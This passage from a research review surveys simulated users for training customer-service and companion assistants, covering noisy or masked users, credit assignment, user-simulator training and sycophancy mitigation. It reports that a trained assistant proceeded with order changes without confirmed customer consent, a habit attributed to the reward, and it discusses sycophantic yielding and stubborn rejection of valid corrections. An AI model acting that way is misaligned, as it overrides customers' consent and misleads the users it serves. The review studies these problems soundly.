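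The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B again on the same number of dialogues, but with difficult customers in 60% of them. One version used the four behaviours equally often, while the other used incomplete messages in half of the difficult dialogues.

| Training dialogues | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
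| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| Equal mix | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| More incomplete messages | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The equal mix raised the average by 8.1 points without lowering the score with cooperative customers. Impossible requests account for about 60% of that gain. The model trained only on cooperative customers had no training examples of an assistant declining a request and moving on, so when a request was impossible, it looked up the same instructions an average of 1.86 times per dialogue, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers. The gains for the other three behaviours were four to five points, small enough that another training run might change them noticeably.

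This is the clearest result in favour of difficult users, but the test used the same simulator as the training, with no human users. The small model also trained on good replies to the difficult customers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote these replies, and the researchers kept only successful dialogues, so the small model could copy what worked. In reinforcement learning, the assistant has to find such replies itself.

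### Mixing difficult and easy practice

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with simulated users who could be ambiguous, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details. The tools could also fail or return incomplete or incorrect results.

The assistant made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with such noise. When assigning credit, the researchers compared noisy attempts only with other noisy ones, so a good reply to a confusing customer didn't lose credit because the task was easier with a clear one. They started without noise and increased it whenever the assistant's success rate in noisy attempts came within five points of its rate in clean ones.

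The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, increasing gradually | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Training with moderate noise improved the assistant's results on noisy tests and did not hurt them on tests without noise, but adding noise to every training attempt removed most of the benefit of training. The simulated user was Qwen2.5-72B in training and GPT-4.1 in testing, so the assistant had learned more than the quirks of a single simulator. On shop tasks, the assistant trained with noise wrote about twice as much as one trained without it, which real customers might not like.

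Chen and colleagues did not test noisy users separately from noisy tools, so the users may have contributed little. Several of them also built the noisy test, and its disturbances probably resemble those in training. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* similarly reports large gains under noise and no loss on standard tests. Chen and colleagues include Meituan employees, so this is not independent confirmation.

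### Changing only what reaches the assistant

To isolate one kind of difficulty, Bao and colleagues left the simulated user unchanged and corrupted its messages before they reached the assistant. A simulator prompted to be vague may also forget facts or change its goal, so a difference in the trained assistant could have several causes.

The software splits each reply into sentences and has a 0.2 or 0.4 probability of replacing each one with the word "inaudible" in brackets. It never masks the opening message or the marker that ends the conversation. The simulator's context contains its own messages in full, with no sign that anything is missing. If the customer says "Refund my card, please. I don't want store credit", the assistant may receive only one of the two sentences.

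Before settling on this design, Bao and colleagues varied the simulator's size, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 assistant with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model as the user. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant outperformed the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage had disappeared, and the differences were within the variation between repeated tests. Size alone therefore didn't make one simulator a reliably stronger or weaker user than the other.

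In the main experiment, the 120-billion-parameter model always played the user. Bao and colleagues used GRPO to train assistants of 2 and 4 billion parameters on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks derived from MultiWOZ. They tested every assistant with both clear and masked users. The table covers the 4-billion-parameter assistant, with 40% masking in the masked tests.

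| Users in training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rising from 0% to 40% | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

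Every assistant did worse when its user was masked. The one trained with clear users dropped 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. Training with masked users recovered little of this. The largest gain over training with clear users was 3.2 points, while three runs with identical settings on ToolWOZ differed by as much as 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, training with constant masking also made the larger assistant score 7 to 9 points lower with clear users.

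Bao and colleagues conclude that training with masked users gave no benefit beyond this variation, but a small benefit is still possible. The assistant trained with masking was slightly ahead in the masked test in six of the table's eight comparisons, and an experiment of this size could miss a real gain of two or three points. The smaller assistant's results are less encouraging, because on ToolWOZ the mixture and the rising schedule lowered its success with clear users by 9 to 11 points and did not improve its success with masked ones.

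It is unclear why Chen and colleagues found a benefit and Bao and colleagues did not. Mixing easy and difficult practice can't be the whole explanation, since both groups tried it. Chen and colleagues used larger models, many more attempts per task and separate credit for noisy attempts. The type of noise also differed. An ambiguous customer can still explain what they meant, but the assistant can't recover a masked sentence unless the customer happens to repeat it.

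### Why asking more often did not help

An assistant that has missed a sentence could ask for it again. Bao and colleagues told their assistants that replies might be incomplete and instructed them to ask before using a tool. The assistants asked about five times as often after a masked reply, but success on ToolWOZ changed little. It rose 1.9 points for the untrained assistant and fell 1.2 points for the one trained with clear users.

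To find out what would have helped, the researchers picked 150 moments where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed and continued the conversation from each one in several ways. Restoring the full reply raised the average score by 11.0 points. Having the assistant ask once, at that moment, raised it by 4.5. Asking after every masked reply raised it by only 1.3, and telling the assistant which booking details were missing raised it by 1.5.

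A later check found that in 39 of the 150 cases, masking had not removed any required booking detail. In the 105 correctly labelled cases, asking one well-timed question gained 3.0 points, about a quarter of the 11.8 gained by restoring the reply. Asking constantly probably did worse because each question uses one of the assistant's 16 turns, and the answer may be masked too.

Bao and colleagues estimate that missing names, order numbers, email addresses and similar details explain only about one of the 12.7 points lost on τ²-bench. When masking hid such a detail, the trained assistant asked for it 76% of the time and almost always got an answer.

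Another experiment added a small reward when the assistant requested missing information. This changed neither its behaviour nor its success, because different attempts usually received the same bonus.

### Crediting individual turns

Bao and colleagues developed state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO) as an alternative to GRPO, which gives every turn equal credit. In STAGPO, the assistant writes a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what the last few tool calls returned. The software then looks for turns in different attempts at the same task whose notes describe the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended.

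In simplified form, turn $t$ of attempt $i$ receives the credit

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s} + \frac{\gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i - \bar{G}}{s}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO credit. In the second, $T_i$ is the number of turns in the attempt, and $\gamma = 0.95$ gives slightly more credit for reaching success sooner. $\bar{G}$ is the average of $\gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$ over the matching turns.

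Bao and colleagues give an invented example in which an assistant tries to book a restaurant eight times and succeeds in half of them. In three attempts, the assistant at one point knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two of these it asks for the day and later succeeds, while in the third it books without knowing the day and fails. Standard GRPO gives the premature booking a credit of −1, the same as every other turn in that failed attempt. STAGPO gives it −2.09, so training discourages that action more strongly.

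On ToolWOZ with 40% masking in both training and testing, the smaller assistant reached 76.8% with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. The larger one reached 81.5% with STAGPO and 74.8% with GRPO. The gain came from comparing turns, since assistants that wrote the same notes but received ordinary GRPO credit did no better than those without notes.

STAGPO also depended on a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, on 33 of the assistant's own successful dialogues. Without this fine-tuning, the smaller assistant scored 67.1%, lower than with GRPO. STAGPO's benefit was much less certain on τ²-bench, where the smaller assistant scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 39.6% with GRPO after the same fine-tuning.

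Better credit assignment can improve an assistant even without more difficult users. Bao and colleagues trained two assistants with STAGPO and clear users, then tested them on ToolWOZ with 40% masking. The smaller assistant scored 72.9% and the larger one 80.8%. Training with masked users instead added 3.9 points for the smaller assistant but only 0.7 for the larger one. Most of the larger assistant's improvement therefore came from the training method and did not require masked users.

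### Lost information, vagueness and disagreement

Masking a customer's message creates a different problem for the assistant than vagueness does. Suppose the customer with the tight linen shirt wants a card refund, and masking removes the sentence asking for it. The customer has already decided, and the marker tells the assistant that something is missing, so the assistant needs to have the sentence repeated or find the answer elsewhere. If a vague customer writes "can you sort this out", the assistant has to notice without a marker that the request could mean an exchange or a refund, and the customer may not have decided yet.

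Disagreement is different because the customer's message is complete. If the customer writes "no, your own policy says you can refund my card", the assistant has to check the policy and then either correct itself or explain why the customer is mistaken. Asking the customer to repeat the objection would only annoy them.

Bao and colleagues' result is therefore no evidence that practice with pushback is useless. Shim and colleagues didn't test this kind of pushback either, because their impatient customer gets angry about failures and delays and can be just as angry when the assistant is right. An assistant could learn to stay calm with this customer without learning to re-examine a claim.

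One side finding bears on pushback. An assistant should get the customer's agreement before changing an order. When masking hid the customer's "yes", the assistant couldn't tell whether the reply was a "yes" or a "no". The untrained 4-billion-parameter assistant asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with clear users on τ²-bench, it went ahead 78% of the time. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on the final state of the database. Customers who nearly always say yes probably make the habit worse, since going ahead then seldom lowers the reward.

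## Making the simulated user more realistic

A developer can make simulated users more like people by rewriting the prompt, which takes almost no effort, or by training a new model to play the user, which takes days of computing and a large collection of real conversations. Adding rules that control what the simulated user may reveal takes more effort than rewriting the prompt and usually less than training a new model.

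### Longer instructions

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the prompt using what they had learned from their human participants. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this new prompt with the standard τ-bench prompt on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks.

They scored both versions with their User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each habit, such as the share of polite messages, they compare the simulator's value $M$ with people's value $H$:

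$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

The researchers average these scores within four groups: style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. The index is the mean of the four group averages and two further scores. One compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users on tasks of similar difficulty, and the other compares the ratings that simulated and human users give the agent. When the researchers compared separate batches of human participants with each other, the index was 92.7.

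| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
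| User-Sim Index | not applicable | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With the new prompt, the simulated user was less polite and gave information later, but it became too uncertain. The instruction to show frustration didn't work, since emotional words became rarer.

Most of the fall in the index came from two of its parts. The score for reactions to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users widened from 18 to 29 percentage points. The drop in the reaction score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula compares ratios. A fall in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score for that habit from 100 to 70, although over 50 tasks it probably amounts to a few messages. The wider gap in success rates is more worrying for training, because it means the new prompt distorted how difficult the tasks were.

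Zhou and colleagues say that such a small experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt. Phan and colleagues describe a related finding from RealUserSim, a 2026 benchmark that compares simulated conversations with real ones. Written instructions tended to make simulators exaggerate the requested behaviour, and some models exaggerated more than others. A prompt that works for one simulator may therefore need retuning for another.

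### Releasing information only when the assistant earns it

A simulated user told to reveal its needs gradually may add one fact per message, so the assistant can learn everything by waiting. A release rule instead makes what the user reveals depend on what the assistant does. M R and colleagues used a simple rule of this kind, in which simulated users describing pictures answered only what the assistant asked.

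*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed rule for simulating users of companion agents, which are chatbots that offer emotional support. Each simulated user has a list of things it might say, each of which is a surface fact, a feeling or a deep vulnerability. It also has a trust level from 0 to 4, which the companion can't see. A program updates the level after each reply from the companion, and the level limits how deep the user's next message can go.

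| The companion's reply | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Reflects a feeling accurately, without judging it or rushing to advice | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Has kept this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Rises to 3 if it was 2 |
| Also responds well to a feeling the user has disclosed | Rises to 4 if it was 3 |
| Continues at the same standard | No change |
| Rushes into advice | No change, but the run of good replies starts again |
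| Is bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges, lectures or touches on something the user is sensitive about | Falls by 1 |

The user reveals a deep vulnerability only at level 4, so the companion can't draw it out with one well-phrased question. If the companion lectures the user at level 3, it has to earn levels 3 and 4 again, and the user becomes guarded about whatever they were starting to say. Reaching a level allows the user to disclose an item but doesn't require it, because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, the simulator would just release information after a delay.

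The rule was designed for testing companions, and a developer who used it for training would need to check what it rewards. At level 3, a bland reply lowers the level by two, while a lecture lowers it by only one. The simulated user's guardedness after a lecture partly offsets this difference, but an assistant rewarded only for reaching deep disclosures might still learn to lecture when it has nothing better to offer.

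Liu and colleagues trained this behaviour into a model. Real conversations alone couldn't teach it, because raters judged the companion good in only 2.28% of about 31,000 rated conversations, leaving few examples of a user opening up to good replies. The researchers therefore generated dialogues in which the same persona met companions that behaved consistently and others that improved or got worse partway through. These dialogues made up 60% of the Chinese training set, and without them the behaviour almost disappeared. The real conversations made the simulator's messages more like people's.

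A prompted GPT-5.3 could also follow the rule, but only when its prompt stated which gate each item was behind. Listing the gates in the prompt is the cheaper option for a developer who already uses a strong prompted simulator.

Some evidence suggests that the details matter. When Liu and colleagues removed the item-by-item rules from the training data, the simulator's ranking of 12 companion agents changed by more than a repeat run would explain, although the agents' scores showed no detectable change. Their released simulator's results had a correlation of 0.993 with a published leaderboard of companions, but that leaderboard came from simulated users built on the same mechanism, so this is weak evidence of agreement with people. They also didn't train any companions with their simulator.

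The customer with the tight linen shirt could mention the card refund only when the assistant asks how to return the money or offers store credit, since a shop dialogue doesn't need levels of trust. The developer has to decide what counts as asking, and should exclude catch-all questions, an exploit that Deng and colleagues guarded against.

### Fine-tuning on people's messages

Prompts and release rules don't change the simulator's underlying tendencies. That requires training on text that people wrote, as Naous and colleagues did when they built UserLM-8b from WildChat.

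1. They removed near-duplicates, including one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They then assigned each person's conversations entirely to training, validation or testing, which left 343,951 for training.
2. GPT-4o summarised each conversation as a one-sentence intent.
3. They reversed the roles, so that the model learned to write the person's messages with ChatGPT's replies as context.
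4. After ChatGPT's last reply, they added a special end token for the model to predict, so that it would learn when people leave.
5. They started from a base model, Llama-3-8B, and updated all its parameters. This took 227 hours on four graphics processors.

A conversation with $K$ user messages gives $K+1$ training examples, or 1,047,930 in total. In the notation used for the basic loop, the loss for one conversation is

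$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log q_\phi(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$$

Here $q_\phi$ is the simulator, $\Psi$ is the intent, and $u_{K+1}$ is the end token. This mirrors the assistant's loss in supervised fine-tuning.

The table gives each model's perplexity on real users' messages, where lower is better. The WildChat messages came from people whose conversations weren't in UserLM's training data.

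| Model | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, without intent | PRISM, with intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 48.1 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.4 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| USP-8b | 21.8 | 50.9 | 30.2 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.3 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

The base model was a better starting point than the assistant, even though it predicted users' messages less well before either was trained to play the user. When Naous and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter assistant in the same way as the base model, its perplexity on PRISM was 27.3, far higher than that of the version trained from the base model. They suggest that training an assistant on generated text moves it away from how people write, while a base model, trained mostly on human text, can learn either role.

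Giving UserLM-8b the intent halved its perplexity on PRISM. Some of that improvement may be artificial, because the intents can include aims that the person revealed only later. Perplexity also measures how well the simulator predicts the continuation of a real conversation, so it doesn't show what happens once the simulator's own odd messages accumulate.

For full conversations, Naous and colleagues added the limits on length and repetition described earlier and stopped UserLM-8b from starting messages with "I", "You" or "Here", because it did so repeatedly. They warn that its base model probably had no safety training and that UserLM-8b may be more prone to toxic language, so a developer should filter its messages before training on the replies.

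Predicting messages well also doesn't make a simulator a good judge. *OdysSim* (2026), which introduced the Osim family of simulators, measured perplexity on several kinds of human behaviour. UserLM-8b scored 11.6 on conversations, slightly better than the best general-purpose model (12.2). On evaluation and judgement tasks it scored 12.9, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with general extra training scored 6.9. Perplexities from different model families aren't strictly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues also found that UserLM-8b's survey ratings agreed less with human ratings than those of most prompted simulators. A developer who uses such a simulator to write messages should get the reward from another source.

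### Learning why people reply as they do

A model can imitate a person's writing style without capturing the reasons behind what they wrote. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to infer the user's state before it writes a reply. Given a news post and a profile of the user, the simulator states the user's likely stance, emotion and similar traits, such as empathy towards the victims. A judge model compares each statement with the person's real reply, and reinforcement learning rewards statements that fit. The simulator uses its statements about the user in its reasoning when it writes the reply.

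Wu and Khatua first spent about a month trying to avoid collecting real replies. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, they describe asking language models to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. With a basic prompt, a model gave a balanced answer. With a better prompt, it chose a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users also mocked the post, reacted emotionally, or discussed why Reddit had become so political.

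They then trained two simulators with the same method, one on 10,000 synthetic replies and the other on about 10,000 real ones. The reward, similarity in meaning to the target reply, rose steadily for the synthetic replies and barely changed for the real ones. To find out why, they measured how predictable each kind of reply was to Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's synthetic replies were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while people's were less predictable and much more varied. A simulator trained to match synthetic replies can therefore appear to improve just by writing more like other language models.

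The reward on real replies may also have stayed flat because two people can answer the same post in completely different ways, so even a perfect simulator would often fail to match the particular reply in the data. The experiment shows that progress on synthetic replies is a misleading measure, but it doesn't show that a simulator can't learn from real replies. Wu and Khatua also think that synthetic data could work better with more varied prompts or with real replies as a starting point.

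Their result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' use of generated dialogues. Liu and colleagues wanted the simulator to follow a rule they had written, which generated dialogues can demonstrate, even though generated replies are a poor source for the range of things people say.

### MIMESIS

MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues at Meta published in October 2026, combines several of these methods. They first trained Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.

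The next stage used ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The simulator learned to write these thoughts privately before each message. MIMESIS can therefore learn from the user's own account, whereas *HumanLM* has to infer the user's state from the public reply because ordinary logs don't include these thoughts.

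Phan and colleagues found that training on public messages alone made the model reason less. On the MISTAKES test, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning and scored 60.7. After training on public messages, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7. The finished MIMESIS model wrote 583 words and scored 63.0, though parts of the training besides the restored reasoning may have contributed to the higher score.

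GPT-5.6 then searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for awkward user behaviour and grouped the results into 13 types. In the most common type (40.7% of cases), the user judged the answer by a standard they had never stated. In others, the user added requirements after the assistant had made progress (13.4%) or did not properly answer a clarifying question (11.1%).

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks and a set of customer-support scenarios. In two-thirds of the scenarios, the simulator had to show one of the 13 behaviours, and in the rest it behaved normally. A judge model scored whether the behaviour appeared ($e$), whether it came at a sensible point ($p$), how natural it was ($n$), and whether the user stayed consistent with the scenario ($c$):

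$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

The researchers halved the reward when the simulator described its behaviour instead of showing it. Before this stage, the larger model described its behaviour in 41% of conversations, with phrases such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now". These descriptions largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

This formula gives consistency little weight. A simulator that performs the behaviour perfectly but contradicts the scenario throughout still scores 0.9 out of 1. The larger model's consistency nevertheless rose slightly during training, but a developer who needs exact order numbers and refund rules should check them separately.

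A judge model still distinguished MIMESIS-9B's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time, compared with about 92% for conversations generated by Claude Opus 5, the best prompted model on this test.

Phan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B as an assistant, using 100 steps of GRPO on five kinds of task, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS-9B as the user. They then tested it on those kinds of task and three new ones, with nine simulators not used in training. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS, and the assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine simulators. Adding the coaching method described earlier, which uses the simulated user's private thoughts, raised the average to 31.1.

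The gains varied between tasks. With Ditto-8B, another trained simulator, as the test user, training with MIMESIS raised the persuasion score from 42.5 to 63.5. The τ-bench score stayed at 14.55, and the travel-planning score fell from 14.5 to 11.7. The experiment shows that the benefit carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but it didn't test whether people would notice it, because all the test users were simulated.

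### Why a human-trained simulator can do worse on service tasks

In open conversation, people preferred the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a human-trained simulator. On τ-bench, however, Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b behaved less like people than many prompted models did. It scored 62.0 on their index, while the best prompted model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

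Phan and colleagues later tested newer simulators on the same tasks but without the survey ratings, so the table leaves those ratings out for every simulator and averages the other five parts. The scores for the first three simulators come from Zhou and colleagues' tests, and those for the last three come from Phan and colleagues' tests.

| Simulated user | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions to errors | Agent's success | Average |
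|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 68.8 |
| UserLM-8b, human-trained | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 55.2 | 89.8 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 76.7 |
| Osim-8B, human-trained | 62.1 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 80.4 |
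| MIMESIS-9B, human-trained | 51.8 | 87.6 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 80.2 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute UserLM-8b's poor result to weak instruction-following. This is plausible, because the model was trained on one-sentence intents and on text of at most 2,048 tokens, while a model playing a τ-bench customer has to keep track of names, dates, preferences and fallback plans, sometimes through a long exchange. Size alone can't explain the result, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is slightly smaller but had assistant training, did better with only a prompt.

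This explanation is probably incomplete. UserLM-8b also scored below both prompted models from the same test on style, where it should have had an advantage. It used expressions of certainty, such as "definitely", in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. WildChat consists of people asking a chatbot for things, so UserLM-8b may have been trained on few examples of customers answering an agent's questions. Training the same model on customer-service conversations with detailed intents would help separate the two causes, but neither group did this.

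The newer results show that a simulator trained on human messages can also do well on service tasks. MIMESIS-9B averaged 80.2, or 73.9 without the training on awkward behaviours. Qwen3.5-9B, the model it is based on, averaged 57.8 when prompted. Unlike UserLM-8b, MIMESIS-9B was trained on whole tasks, including customer support, as well as on predicting messages.

The figures for the agent's success are less certain than those for behaviour, because Phan and colleagues seem to have compared a stronger agent's results with simulated users to a weaker agent's earlier results with people. If so, the success rates could look similar even if the simulated users were harder to help than people.

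Osim-8B has the opposite weakness to UserLM-8b. It beat GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, but on RealUserSim, which uses WildChat conversations, it scored 57.7, compared with 76.5 for GPT-5.5 and 94.0 for MIMESIS-9B. A simulator that learned from people can therefore still be a poor choice for a particular kind of dialogue.

A human-trained simulator such as UserLM-8b is a reasonable choice for general chat, where a one-sentence intent is enough. A strong prompted model with a goal tracker and release rules is safer for bookings and returns, where one wrong date can ruin the dialogue. A newer human-trained simulator may be better still if it has also been trained on similar tasks. A developer could also keep the facts in software and give a human-trained simulator only the fact it needs for its next message, which would rely less on the simulator's ability to follow instructions. None of these groups tested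 that combination.

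## Adding disagreement and teaching the right reply to it

A developer can make a simulated user object more often by writing objections into its intent, but the assistant also has to reply correctly to each one. It should change its answer if a customer points out a line in the returns policy that it overlooked, but not if the customer only says "no, you're wrong" for the third time.

### When to change an answer and when to keep it

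The first five examples below involve a shop that gives card refunds within 30 days, and the last two involve a family dispute over an inheritance.

| The user's objection | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a fact, with evidence | "your returns page says card refunds are ok" | Check the page and correct the answer |
| Right on a fact, without evidence | "pretty sure you can refund cards" | Check again, and change the answer if the check finds a mistake |
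| Wrong on a fact, only repeating | "no, it's 60 days" | Keep the answer and explain it differently if the first explanation was unclear |
| Wrong on a fact, with a new reason | "i got 60 days at christmas" | Address the reason (the Christmas extension has ended), then keep the answer |
| About the user's own wishes | "i don't want store credit" | Follow the user's wishes as far as the rules allow |
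| About values, only repeating | "he deserves nothing, end of" | Keep the view, acknowledge the disagreement and leave the decision to the user |
| About values, with a new reason | "mum already gave him his share" | Explain what the reason changes and revise the view to that extent |

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. This matters when a developer labels replies using an answer key. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong date for a battle, and the user gives the right one but no source. The assistant has no way to check. If training rewards it for switching to the user's date, it learns to accept unsupported claims, because nothing in the conversation distinguishes this user from one who is wrong. A better reply would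 admit uncertainty and suggest where to check the date.

### How one-sided objections teach stubbornness

Wrong objections are easier to script than correct ones, because a correct objection requires the assistant to make a mistake first. For a wrong objection, the developer can take a question with a known answer, have the assistant answer correctly, and have the simulated user insist on a different answer.

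Suppose that 950 of 1,000 scripted objections are wrong. An assistant that never changes its answer gives the right final answer 95% of the time. Another assistant checks each objection and correctly judges 90% of the valid ones and 90% of the wrong ones, so it gives the right final answer only 90% of the time. A reward for right final answers therefore favours the stubborn assistant, even though it rejects all 50 valid objections and the other assistant accepts 45 of them.

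More generally, if a share $w$ of objections is wrong and an assistant judges a share $a$ correctly, then

$$\text{score if it never yields} = w, \qquad \text{score if it checks} = a$$

An assistant that checks objections scores higher than a stubborn one only when $a$ is greater than $w$. If half the objections were wrong, the stubborn assistant would score 50% and the one that checks would still score 90%. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem. If 95% of the replies defend the first answer, the assistant can reduce its loss on most of them by learning to open with a defence, whatever the objection. A test with the same mix of objections would not reveal this.

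### Pressure-Tune

Every user objection is wrong in the training data for Pressure-Tune, a method introduced in *Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). The 11,190 dialogues are based on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each dialogue starts with a question and a correct answer from the assistant. The user then says the answer is wrong and suggests a randomly chosen incorrect option. In one dialogue, the assistant says that a pine tree makes food in its needles, and the user insists that it makes food in its root.

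The researchers gave a stronger model the question, the user's suggestion and the correct answer. They told it to write the assistant's next reply, explaining why the suggestion was wrong and defending the original answer. They then fine-tuned small open models on these replies.

In the test, the user replied to the assistant's first answer by suggesting a different, wrong answer, whether or not the first was correct. The resistance rate is the share of these suggestions that the assistant did not adopt.

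| Assistant | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Resistance before | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.2% | 82.3% | 29.6% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.8% | 89.6% | 1.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.3% | 80.5% | 0.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 76.8% | 6.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.0% | 76.2% | 5.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 85.2% | 48.3% | 95.7% |

Resistance rose sharply, and accuracy fell noticeably only for Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit didn't always carry over to questions where the user stated a wrong belief at the start. Llama-3-8B rejected 26.3% of those beliefs before training and 33.3% after.

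The paper's abstract says Pressure-Tune keeps the assistant responsive to valid feedback, but none of the experiments tests how it responds to a correct objection. Since every suggestion in the follow-up test is wrong, an assistant that ignored all objections would score 100%.

### What happens to valid corrections

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested correct objections, using 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly. The user tentatively suggested the right answer to each. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. The user gave no evidence, so rejecting a correction wasn't always unreasonable, but an assistant that rechecked its answer should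 have found some of its mistakes.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization to train four small models to keep correct answers under pressure. They then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one. On a fact-checking dataset, training cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding to unsupported pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut the model's rate of valid corrections by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same note as their own view, the correction rate fell by 48.9 points.

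Training a model to yield less doesn't always make it worse at using evidence. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training made Llama-3.1-8B yield less and correct itself more. Across the four models and four datasets, training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in nine of those 12 the model became worse at using at least one of the two forms of evidence.

Training on both behaviours together helped. On the fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 26.4 points less and didn't get worse at using evidence. But in seven of the 16 cases, the two behaviours still didn't improve together. Every note in these tests supported the right answer, so a model could do well by trusting every note. Training data should therefore also include misleading evidence, or the assistant may learn to yield whenever a user cites something.

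An earlier method, from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), balanced the data directly. Two models debated trivia questions, and the researchers preferred replies that led to more correct answers later in the debate. Examples of rightly resisting were more common than examples of rightly yielding, so they discarded some of them. Their test had equal numbers of each. Training only on resistance made models reject good corrections too, while balanced training raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 63.9%. Balanced training was slightly less effective against misinformation. Llama-3.1-70B accepted misinformation 60.8% of the time before training, 15.1% after training only to resist, and 22.7% after balanced training.

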